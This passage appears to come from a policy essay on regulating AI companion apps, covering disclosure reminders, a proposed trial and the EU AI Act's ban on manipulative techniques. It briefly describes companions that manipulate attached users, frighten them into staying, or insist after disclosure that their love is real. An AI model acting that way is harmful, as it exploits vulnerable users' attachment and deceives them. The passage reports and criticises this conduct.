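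The critics warn of a possible harm, but none of the experiments described so far measured how attached users respond to such reminders. The harm is plausible if, as one user told interviewers, analyzing the algorithm ruins the romance. Losing some of the romance might help a person whose companion is manipulating them, but it could hurt someone whose companion is getting them through a bad night. A trial could randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders among existing companion users and measure their distress, their time on the app, and whether they recognize manipulative messages.

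The companion's next message could matter as much as the reminder. Neither state's law, as passed, stops the companion from adding that although it is an AI, its love is real. An attached user might find this more moving than the reminder, and might even take the admission as a sign of honesty.

A rule about a companion's conduct avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on users to notice anything. The AI Act has had such a rule since February 2025. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover a companion that frightens someone into staying, even if the person knows it is an AI. But a regulator would have to show that the technique impaired the person's ability to decide, and researchers have barely begun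 to measure that in people who are attached to a companion.
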